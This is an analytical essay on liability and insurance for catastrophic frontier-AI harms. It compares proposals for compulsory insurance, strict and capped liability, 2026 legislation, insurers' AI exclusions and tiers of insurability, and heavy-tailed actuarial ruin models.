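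For losses above that layer, Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do, and the government could provide a backstop. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the harm that nearly happened. Suppose the $50 billion developer has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a near miss. An award of $9.5 billion each time would cost it an average of $950 million a year, which is the part of the expected cost of a catastrophe that it would otherwise escape. The developer could pay that award, but not a $1 trillion judgment. However, the court would need to know how likely the catastrophe had been, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

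Weil also argues that pricing the insurable layer correctly would reduce the uninsurable risk, because the same precautions reduce both. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since stronger containment would help against an ordinary hack as well as a far worse escape. But a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen may never prevent an ordinary claim, so an insurer whose losses are mostly ordinary would have little reason to reward it.

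### Trout's proposal for strict, exclusive and capped liability

Liability insurance pays claims only if the policyholder is liable, so even a $20 billion policy would pay none if courts decided that AI developers were never liable. American law has not yet settled when they are. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who calls it unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

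*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), written before Trout joined AIUC, proposes settling liability first. The proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological or nuclear weapon), or whether they affect critical infrastructure.

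The developer would be strictly liable for these events, meaning it would pay whether or not it was careless. Trout argues that developers can prevent such accidents most cheaply, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous and the firms using them understand less about how the models work. Strict liability also helps insurers, because they no longer have to predict how a jury would judge the developer's safety testing.

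Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Suppose that, without this rule, the developer, the firm running the model and the cloud provider each buy $1 billion of cover from the same insurer. A $3 billion accident could exhaust all three policies. With exclusive liability, the insurer could sell the developer $3 billion of cover with the same amount at risk. However, the firm running the model would have less reason to be careful.

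The third feature is a cap on liability, set well above what the developer could pay from its own assets. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits liability in practice, so a high cap and compulsory insurance would still increase what victims can collect. Trout expects premiums to become prohibitive without a cap.

Trout adds that raising the cap much above a figure such as $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful, but the paper gives no evidence for this. By the arithmetic above, halving the accident risk is worth $100 million a year to whoever bears the liability under a $200 billion cap and $500 million under a $1 trillion cap, which could justify more expensive precautions. Trout's claim holds only if developers would run out of useful precautions to buy.

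### The winner's curse

Compulsory insurance might help even if every developer could pay for all the harm it caused. Developers have to estimate how dangerous a model will be before they build it, and those that underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it.

Suppose five developers are each thinking of training the same model, which would earn $500 million. The true expected harm is $1 billion, so none of them should train it. They estimate the harm at $200 million, $600 million, $1 billion, $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion. Their average estimate is right, but the developer with the lowest estimate trains the model.

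Trout wants an insurer's premium to replace the developer's own guess about what harm from its AI will cost. A developer that has to pay a $1 billion premium this year can't convince itself that the harm will cost only $200 million.

But insurers can suffer from the same curse. If five insurers had those five estimates, the developer would buy from the one that estimated the harm at $200 million. Trout suggests that insurers charge extra for uncertainty partly to protect themselves against this.

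Weil and Trout expect different insurance markets, which matters for the design of a mandate. Weil relies on competition between insurers to keep premiums accurate. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers did, because no single company could cover the risk. A pool quotes one price, so no overoptimistic rival can undercut it, but it also faces no competition to keep it from overcharging. Trout proposes regulating premiums or encouraging a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers. A government that regulated premiums would have to judge for itself how dangerous the models are, which Weil wanted to avoid.

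### The law in December 2026

No American law appears to require an AI developer to carry liability insurance. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, matters most to insurers because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

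The third proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Weil says would need only an amendment to link its inspections to insurance. That amendment would have to address a clause in the July text that bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An insurer that may have to pay $20 billion on the developer's behalf arguably has such an interest. Weil wants inspectors to have money at stake, which the drafters wanted to avoid.

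Other bills would make developers easier to sue without requiring them to insure. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Insurance generally doesn't pay criminal fines. A few days later Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

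Liability has supporters in the Trump administration too. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules.

After the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, several state legislators put less emphasis on liability and more on making developers publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

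According to PPC Land (2026), an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from civil claims when a model causes 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In April the bill was still in committee, and its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief for developers. Illinois had passed a frontier model safety bill by June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but that may be a different bill.

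A shield like this would leave a compulsory policy with very little to cover, because the developer would owe damages only for intentional or reckless harm, and liability policies usually exclude intentional harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested that requiring insurance would be a better response, because it would push insurers to work out how large the risks are.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written two model bills for states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, badly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Any developer that contributed to the model might have to pay the full amount and then recover shares from the others. The *Frontier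 AI Product Liability Act* would cover smaller harms by treating frontier models as products, but victims would have to show that the model was defective.

Neither bill caps damages or requires insurance. The institute's summary of the first, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures that no insurer could absorb, which may explain the omission.

The ARCH Act could even make insurance harder to buy. It would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The clause is plainly aimed at developers that push the cost onto their business customers, but a liability policy is also a promise to indemnify and defend, and the bill has no exception for insurers. A court would probably read the clause narrowly, but an insurer asked for billions of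 dollars of cover might not want to rely on that. The product liability bill avoids this problem because its ban applies only to companies that help make, distribute or use the model.

### What a mandate would have to specify

The ARCH Act is useful for comparison because it defines who pays and when, even though it doesn't require cover:

| | Weil | Trout | Future of Life Institute (ARCH Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
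| Who must buy cover | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Nobody |
| Minimum cover | Government sets it | No figure | None |
| What triggers liability | Harm for which the law holds the developer liable | A Critical AI Occurrence | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of infrastructure or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Cap on liability | None proposed | Yes, well above the developer's assets | None |
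| Who checks the insurer | Government, using ordinary insurance rules | Premium regulation or a mutual insurer | Not applicable |

Most proposals cover only companies above some threshold of computing power, revenue or spending. This keeps the burden off start-ups, but it may leave out the companies that compulsory insurance would affect most, because a developer worth $1 billion has much less to lose from a catastrophe than one worth $50 billion. The omission matters if small developers can build or modify dangerous models.

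Weil proposes that each policy cover the whole developer for a year, with a new assessment whenever the developer starts a frontier training run or releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. This suits a business that updates its models frequently. But the insurer could decline to renew at the end of the year, so a law would have to specify whether the developer must then stop work.

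A fixed threshold for strict liability makes claims harder to predict. Under the ARCH Act, deaths count towards the threshold over any 12 months. If 40 people die in March, the claims might therefore fall under ordinary negligence until another 60 people die in November, when all 100 deaths would come under strict liability. By then a different insurer may cover the developer, and the two insurers would have to argue over who pays.

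A liability cap can become too low, which is the opposite of the problem with a trigger. A $200 billion cap costs victims very little when the company is worth $50 billion. If the company grows to be worth $500 billion, the same cap protects $300 billion that victims could otherwise have claimed.

Weil expects supervising the insurers to be simple, since the government would only have to apply the usual solvency and conduct rules. But a $20 billion claim with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening may barely affect the result of a one-year solvency test like the European one, so an insurer could pass and still be unable to pay the claim. Weil asks for capital adequate to the losses covered, but deciding what amount is adequate takes a judgment about the models.

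### If no insurer will sell the cover

If insurers refuse to sell the required cover, a mandate becomes a ban on frontier development. A mandate would also give a few insurance companies the power to decide who may build AI.

Weil's first reply is that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a loss history. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and they can charge more where the evidence is thin. Weil adds that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, its activity probably isn't worth the social cost.

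This reply works when insurers quote a high price, but much less well when they refuse to quote one. Even when prices are high, insurers can charge a careful developer less than a careless one. If they refuse to insure either, both developers have to stop, and neither learns what it would have to fix to get coverage.

Trout replies that the liability should be designed so that insurers can cover it, with a cap, a single liable party and a pool. Trout also expects governments to reinsure or indemnify losses that are strictly uninsurable. If commercial insurers stayed away, a mutual insurer could step in. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared research. The developers would put their own money at risk, so nobody would have to persuade an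 outside insurer to take part.

Weil also thinks a mandate would help create the missing market by forcing developers to seek cover. That would fix weak demand, but insurers could still refuse to sell very large limits. A $20 billion policy would be 400 times the largest AI policy now on sale and about 40 times the private layer of US nuclear cover.

Legislators could start with a limit that insurers already offer and raise it as the market grows. That would avoid an accidental ban, but a $500 million policy would raise the $50 billion developer's share of the $1 billion expected cost only from $50 million to $50.5 million. Nearly all the benefit of a policy that size would have to come from the insurer's inspections.

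## The case that AI catastrophes cannot be insured privately

Compulsory cover works only if insurers agree to sell it, and in 2026 more than 60 American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Some analysts think this shows that AI fails the basic tests of an insurable risk.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for judging whether private companies can insure a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang applied these criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), written for the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. They rated each criterion green, yellow or red, with red meaning that generative AI violates it under traditional insurance models.

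| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The problem with generative AI | Red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks on an AI's output, nobody can tell whether its failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | The largest loss is one it can survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and large misinformation incidents could make typical losses high | Yes |
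| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate | Data are scarce and risks vary by use, though claims should become frequent enough in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | It knows nearly as much as the customer | It can't easily check how customers manage AI, and the riskiest customers want cover most | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and customers can pay it | Uncertainty pushes the price up, which hurts small firms | No |
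| Acceptable limits | Customers find the limit worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Policies might pay for harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists three criteria as failed, five as under strain and one as passed. At one point it lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, but its detailed discussion and the Geneva Association's own summary both identify average loss as the criterion that failed.

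Jia and colleagues call their rating exercise "inherently subjective" and offer it as a starting point for discussion. They surveyed 600 people who help buy corporate insurance, but the survey measured demand for cover and could not show whether insurers can supply it. The study covers losses at businesses that use generative AI and leaves wider harms to society for later research, so it does not assess whether pandemics or runaway systems are insurable. Jia and colleagues advise insurers to start selling cover now, in small amounts, and learn from the claims.

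Of the three claimed failures, the one on average loss is the least convincing. CSIS lists losses from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that any premium is a guess. But the list mixes very different events, including $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake video call and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which is only the amount the plaintiff requested. An insurer would price theft, defamation and copyright separately, and a $25 million policy limit would cap its payout on the largest losses.

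CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure. It cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, in which the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Testing and monitoring a customer's agents would help. But for catastrophes, the developer doesn't know the odds either. Its main advantage over the insurer is knowing about near misses it hasn't reported.

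### Exclusions in new policies

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. On January 1, 2026, its generative AI exclusions took effect for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures people or damages property. Any insurer that uses ISO's wording can add them.

W. R. Berkley went further in late 2025 with an exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. It applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a client sued an accountant over an arithmetic mistake and wrongly alleged that the accountant had used a chatbot, the insurer might be able to refuse the claim.

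According to CSIS, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax Financial have also filed for AI exclusions. The news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. These approvals are weak evidence of whether AI is insurable, because commissioners look mainly at solvency and consumer protection and don't generally tell insurers which risks to accept.

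Some of these insurers only want the option to exclude AI claims. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Chubb's chief executive expects both exclusions and separate AI cover, and the company is already involved in both. It takes part in an insurance programme for Google Cloud customers that added AI cover in May 2025.

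Exclusions hurt businesses that use AI partly because they have little recourse against their AI suppliers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. Suppose a firm pays OpenAI $100,000 a year for a model, and its agent causes a $5 million injury claim. The firm can recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI, and if its general liability policy excludes AI, it must pay the other $4.9 million itself.

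The gap in cover is real, but one popular measure of it is misleading. Jia and colleagues reproduce a grid, adapted from 2023 work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and treats the grid as showing that insurers are retreating. Most of those combinations were never likely to be insured. Employment insurance, for example, doesn't cover patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved. The grid also can't show the effect of exclusions that insurers filed two years after the work it is based on.

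### Silent cover in older policies

Insurers call the unpriced AI exposure in older policies "silent cover". The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Customers may be counting on the cover anyway, since more than 60% of medium and large firms in the Geneva Association survey believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI.

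Silent cover reduces an insurer's safety loading without the insurer intending it. An insurer that expects $100 million in claims and collects $120 million in premiums has a loading of 20%. If AI adds $10 million of expected claims that the insurer didn't price, the loading falls to about 9%. In the model with exponential claims, the capital needed for a 0.5% chance of ultimate ruin then doubles, from about 31 times the average claim to about 63 times, even if the AI claims are no larger than the others.

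An insurer can restore the loading by charging for AI risk or by excluding it. Excluding is easier because it requires only a form and a regulator's approval, while charging requires an estimate of the claims. That is enough to explain why many insurers excluded AI first, so the exclusions don't imply that these insurers think the risk is uninsurable.

### The four tiers of AI risk

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, revised June) maps which AI risks insurers accept and which they refuse. It lists 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. That makes 1,430 combinations.

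Three people independently assigned each combination one of four codes: explicit cover, silent, excluded or no position. They worked from insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, and used AI models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed any disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still couldn't agree. A single press report was never enough to code a combination as explicit cover or excluded.

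They found 243 combinations with explicit cover, 127 silent ones and 91 exclusions. The other 969 had no relevant or visible position. From the pattern they drew four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Why the risks belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit cover | Invented answers, copyright infringement, data leaks, bias, models that get worse as conditions change | Several insurers name these risks in their public materials |
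| 2. Silent cover | Staff using unapproved AI tools, attackers running up a firm's computing bill | Older policies may or may not pay |
| 3. Exclusion | Drawings and specifications that architects or engineers produce with AI | Some insurers choose not to cover them |
| 4. Outside ordinary private insurance | Agents with a dangerous combination of permissions, false claims about a firm's use of AI, one model failing at many firms | Each one strains a different condition of insurability |

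Leung and colleagues consider only one of the three cases in the last tier a new problem for insurers, which is many firms' dependence on a few model providers. They argue that an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders is easy to trick into leaking data, and that the remedy is to remove one of those abilities. They treat false claims about AI as a form of deliberate deception, which liability insurance has long refused to cover.

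Insurers explicitly covered the risk in 53% of the 461 combinations where they took any position. Leung and colleagues call this an upper bound because they counted a risk as covered if marketing material named it, and the contract may cover less. The figure also gives a small start-up's AI policy the same weight as a standard exclusion that could apply to thousands of businesses.

The tiers are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Unapproved use of AI by staff is in the silent tier even though several insurers exclude it and none explicitly covers it. Insurance coverage also doesn't closely match recorded harm. A companion paper compared the map with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products cover models that get worse over time, a problem that caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. But gradual decline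 rarely makes the news, so incident records probably understate it.

Only one of the 55 threats is a systemic loss, and it concerns many firms failing together. The map therefore provides very little information about a single developer causing a mass-casualty disaster.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, an AI developer, has made the clearest statement about that kind of disaster. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the company disclosed the limits of its insurance and warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

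According to Zeballos-Roig, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is true of many large risks, which is why companies buy cover in layers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a stronger warning, that such losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. Greater capacity would help insurers cover a large loss, but it wouldn't help an insurer that doesn't know how to price the risk.

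Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in these filings, since shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the cover that developers manage to buy is better evidence. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is six times the largest AI policy on general sale, but only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's cover, said the market didn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. According to CSIS, Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements.

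### Unknown odds, enormous losses and simultaneous claims

People who call AI uninsurable often fail to distinguish three claims: that nobody knows the probability of a loss, that the loss is too large, and that many losses would occur at once. Berliner's criteria add to the confusion because none of the nine covers whether losses are independent. CSIS, for example, explains why AI fails the criterion on maximum possible loss mostly by describing one fault that spreads to thousands of policyholders. The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy.

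Unknown probability makes cover expensive but not impossible. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million, and the insurer thinks the annual chance of a full claim could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The expected claim is then between $50,000 and $2.5 million a year. The insurer can charge for the pessimistic end of the range, and the limit still caps its loss if its estimate is wrong. Nuclear insurers started out in a similar position. Some customers will refuse to pay that much, but the insurer can still offer a price.

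A loss can be too large to insure privately even when its probability is known. Suppose a developer's AI has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is only $10 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But an insurer could collect that premium for decades and still have a tiny fraction of the $10 trillion if the pandemic happened. A policy limit would just shift the loss above the limit to the victims.

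Simultaneous claims can ruin an insurer even when every policy is small and it has estimated every probability correctly. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with $10 million limits, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay more than about $190 million in fewer than 1 year in 200. If the claims all come from the same fault, it usually pays nothing, but it has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. To keep its chance of ruin below 1 in 200, it then needs over 50 times as much money as it would with independent claims.

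The strongest argument against private insurance is the size of the possible losses. Damages of $10 trillion would be many thousands of times larger than any limit insurers have offered, and better data wouldn't change that. The argument that many claims would arrive at once is plausible but mostly untested for AI. Its supporters rely on comparisons with ordinary software, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted businesses around the world in 2024. The argument that the probability of a disaster is unknown is the weakest on its own, but it makes the other two problems worse, because an insurer can't tell how much capital to hold.

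### Whether exclusion is only a stage

Insurers have excluded new risks before and later covered them. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused losses under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. The Lloyd's market then required its property insurers to state by 2020 whether they covered such losses. Standalone cyber insurance kept growing, and CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers have moved faster on AI, with exclusions and explicit cover both spreading in 2025 and 2026.

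Brokers are among those who think AI will follow this path. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, saw "very limited claim activity to date". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that many AI risks are existing risks in a new form, and he wasn't certain that any were entirely new to insurance. He also said that insurers couldn't separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions, but the point about causes is a good one. As more businesses use AI in everything they do, a broad exclusion could leave an ordinary liability policy covering very little.

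Terrorism is a better precedent for catastrophes. After IRA bombs hit the City of London in April 1992 and April 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism against commercial property in Britain. Cover survived because the government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer for those losses, in 1993. The United States passed its own terrorism insurance law in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. In both countries, private insurers excluded terrorism for a time and came back only once the government had agreed to bear the worst losses. This history is consistent with the argument that AI catastrophes cannot be insured privately.

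So growth in ordinary AI cover wouldn't settle the dispute about catastrophes, but Leung and colleagues propose some tests of their account of the wider market. That account would look weaker if insurers cut back explicit AI cover after their first losses. They would count new clauses limiting losses from a single model provider as evidence that simultaneous claims are the binding problem. If a major provider failed and many firms lost money, but the insurance market carried on much as before, they would conclude that they had exaggerated that problem.

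The gap between the quotes that different insurers give the same developer would also be a useful sign. It should narrow as claims come in if insurers are learning. If it is still wide after several years, the models are probably changing faster than insurers can learn about them, and AI insurance would then differ from cyber insurance in a way that more time wouldn't fix.

Insuring against catastrophes depends on whether insurers can learn about the danger before it arrives. Insurers learned a great deal from NotPetya and the September 11 attacks, and the industry survived both. They may learn less from small AI accidents. Thousands of claims over refund policies invented by a chatbot would provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, and the first claim that did might be too large for any insurer to pay.

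## What unknown tail probabilities do to ruin models

In the worked example with exponential claims, an insurer with a 20% loading needed capital equal to about 31 average claims to keep its chance of ultimate ruin at 0.5%. That calculation assumes the insurer knows how often claims arrive, how large they are on average and how quickly the probability of a claim falls as its size grows. An insurer covering AI catastrophes knows none of these. Extra capital can make up for some of this ignorance at a tolerable cost, but in other cases the cost is prohibitive or no amount of capital is enough.

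### When a single claim causes ruin

Actuaries often describe severe losses with Pareto-type distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. One of these is the Lomax distribution. If the average claim is 1, the chance that a claim Y exceeds y is

P(Y > y) = (1 + y/(α − 1))^(−α).

The tail index α sets how quickly the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as the loss gets larger. Doubling a large claim size divides the chance of exceeding it by about 4 when α is 2, but only by about 2.8 when α is 1.5. When α is 1 or less, the average claim is infinite, so no premium is high enough.

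Lundberg's bound fails for these claims. It requires a positive number R for which e^(RY) has a finite average, and that average is at least e^(Ry) times the probability that Y exceeds y, for every y. With α = 2 and R = 1/6, the value that worked for exponential claims with a 20% loading, this product is about 1,700 at y = 100 and more than 7 billion at y = 200. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product also grows without limit for smaller R, and the average is infinite for every positive R.

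To replace the bound, we can look at how such an insurer fails. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2026), in *Multivariate ruin in Lévy-driven insurance risk models under heavy tails*, note that ruin typically comes from one exceptionally large claim. So suppose an insurer has gone t years without disaster. It earns θλμ a year on average after claims, so its surplus has grown from u to about u + θλμt. In the next short interval dt, the chance that a claim arrives and exceeds this surplus is λ · P(Y > u + θλμt) dt. Adding up these chances over all future years gives

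ψ(u) ≈ (1/(θμ)) · ∫ from u to ∞ of P(Y > y) dy.

This is the standard result for heavy-tailed claims, and *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (Sakuma and Tashiro, 2026) starts from it. For Lomax claims with an average of 1, evaluating the integral gives a ruin probability of about (1/θ) · (1 + u/(α − 1))^(−(α − 1)). The table shows this probability for an insurer with a 20% loading.

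| Claim sizes | Capital for a 0.5% chance of ultimate ruin, in average claims | The same if the average claim is $10 million | What cuts the chance of ruin by another factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 31 | $307 million | 14 more average claims |
| Lomax, tail index 2 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 10 times the capital |
| Lomax, tail index 1.75 | 7,500 | $75 billion | 22 times the capital |
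| Lomax, tail index 1.5 | 500,000 | $5 trillion | 100 times the capital |

The formula becomes exact only as capital grows without limit, and at a tail index of 2 it is several per cent too low. That error is small compared with the differences between the rows. All four insurers have the same average claim and charge the same premium.

The $5 trillion figure also depends on the infinite horizon. Under the one-year test, an insurer that expects 200 claims a year with a tail index of 1.5 needs capital equal to about 540 average claims, which is still nearly 40 times the 14 it needs when claims are exponential.

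Heavy tails also leave ruined insurers with larger shortfalls. When claims have a tail index of 2, the formula implies that about half of ruined insurers end up short by more than their starting capital. When the index is 1.5, about half are short by more than three times their starting capital. Sakuma and Tashiro study rules that let an insurer carry on for a while with a negative surplus, as a lenient supervisor might allow. They prove that for heavy-tailed claims and large capital, these rules make almost no difference to the chance of ruin, provided the rules rarely save an insurer with a very large shortfall.

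The result depends mainly on the tail index. Zapata (2026), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema*, reaches a similar conclusion for a portfolio that fails when its largest claim exceeds all its premium income. The ruin probability falls only as a power of the portfolio's size, at a rate that depends on the tail index and how cautiously the insurer prices. Other details of the loss distribution, which are often hard to estimate, don't affect this rate.

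The tail index is hard to estimate too. Suppose the true index is 2 and an insurer estimates it from ten large losses. The range within one standard error runs from about 1.5 to about 2.9. The capital requirement differs by a factor of 500 between an index of 1.5 and an index of 2, but the insurer would need about 35 large losses before those two values were two standard errors apart.

### A floor that capital cannot lower

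An insurer can also be wrong about how often claims arrive. *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks* (Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, 2011) treats the claim frequency as a random number, drawn once at the start, that the insurer never observes. The ruin probability is then the average of the ordinary ruin probabilities over the possible frequencies.

At some of those frequencies, expected claims may equal or exceed the premium, and ruin is then certain however much capital the insurer holds. *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition* (Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys, 2023) gives a simplified proof for the case where the two are equal, which is a safety loading of zero. As capital grows, the ruin probability therefore falls towards the probability that expected claims equal or exceed the premium, but never below it.

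Suppose an insurer collects $120 million a year in premiums. It thinks there is a 90% chance that expected claims are $100 million a year and a 10% chance that they are $130 million. Individual claims follow an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million. With $307 million of capital, the chance of ultimate ruin is 0.5% if expected claims are $100 million and 100% if they are $130 million, or about 10.5% overall. Raising the capital to $10 billion lowers the overall chance to 10%, and adding more would not reduce it further.

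The floor depends on how much experience lies behind the estimate. Suppose the insurer estimates the frequency from past claims, sets its premium 20% above the resulting expected cost and never changes it. One example in Albrecher and colleagues describes the uncertainty about the frequency with a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. If its spread matches the number of past claims, the floors are:

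| Past claims behind the estimate | Lowest possible chance of ultimate ruin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 0.4% |

Even when claims are ordinary and thin-tailed, an insurer with a 20% loading needs nearly 200 past claims before any amount of capital could bring its chance of ultimate ruin down to 0.5%. The insurer would also need to know the average claim size, which this table takes as given.

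Even the part of the ruin probability above the floor shrinks slowly as capital grows. *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence* shows that for a wide class of such models the probability is about A + B/u when capital u is large, where A is the floor. Doubling the capital only halves the part above A. The decline is slow because the claim frequency may be just below break-even, where the insurer's margin is tiny and a run of bad luck can still ruin it after a long time.

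The floor on the ruin probability disappears if the insurer can rule out every claim frequency that would make the business unprofitable. Even then, uncertainty about the frequency raises the capital requirement when claims are heavy-tailed. Sakuma and Tashiro show that the factor 1/θ in the ruin formula, where θ is the premium's margin over expected claims as a fraction of those claims, becomes its average over the possible frequencies. If the premium is $120 million and expected claims are equally likely to be $90 million or $110 million, the factor is 3 at $90 million and 11 at $110 million. The average is 7, compared with 5 if the insurer knew that expected claims were $100 million. To keep the chance of ruin at 0.5%, the insurer then needs capital of 1,400 times the average claim instead of 1,000 at a tail index of 2, and 980,000 times instead of 500,000 at a tail index of 1.5.

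### Raising the premium after a bad year

But no insurer charges the same premium for ever. In the example with the 10% floor, the unlucky insurer loses only $10 million a year on average. With $307 million of capital, it would typically have decades to notice and raise its premium, and with $10 billion, about a thousand years.

In theory, an insurer can fully offset its uncertainty about claim frequency by adjusting its premium continuously. Suppose it always charges 20% more than its current best estimate of expected claims. If its starting beliefs gave each possible frequency the right probability, its chance of ruin would be exactly the same as if it had known the true frequency all along, because premium income rises in step with claims when they come faster than expected.

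Real insurers usually reprice once a year, and liability claims take years to settle, so they adjust late. An insurer can absorb the delay when claims are frequent and modest. Losing $10 million a year for three years would use up $30 million, a tenth of the insurer's capital in the example. *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u* also suggests a less literal reading of the floor, as the chance that an insurer with little room to raise its premiums finds that the business can't make money and stops.

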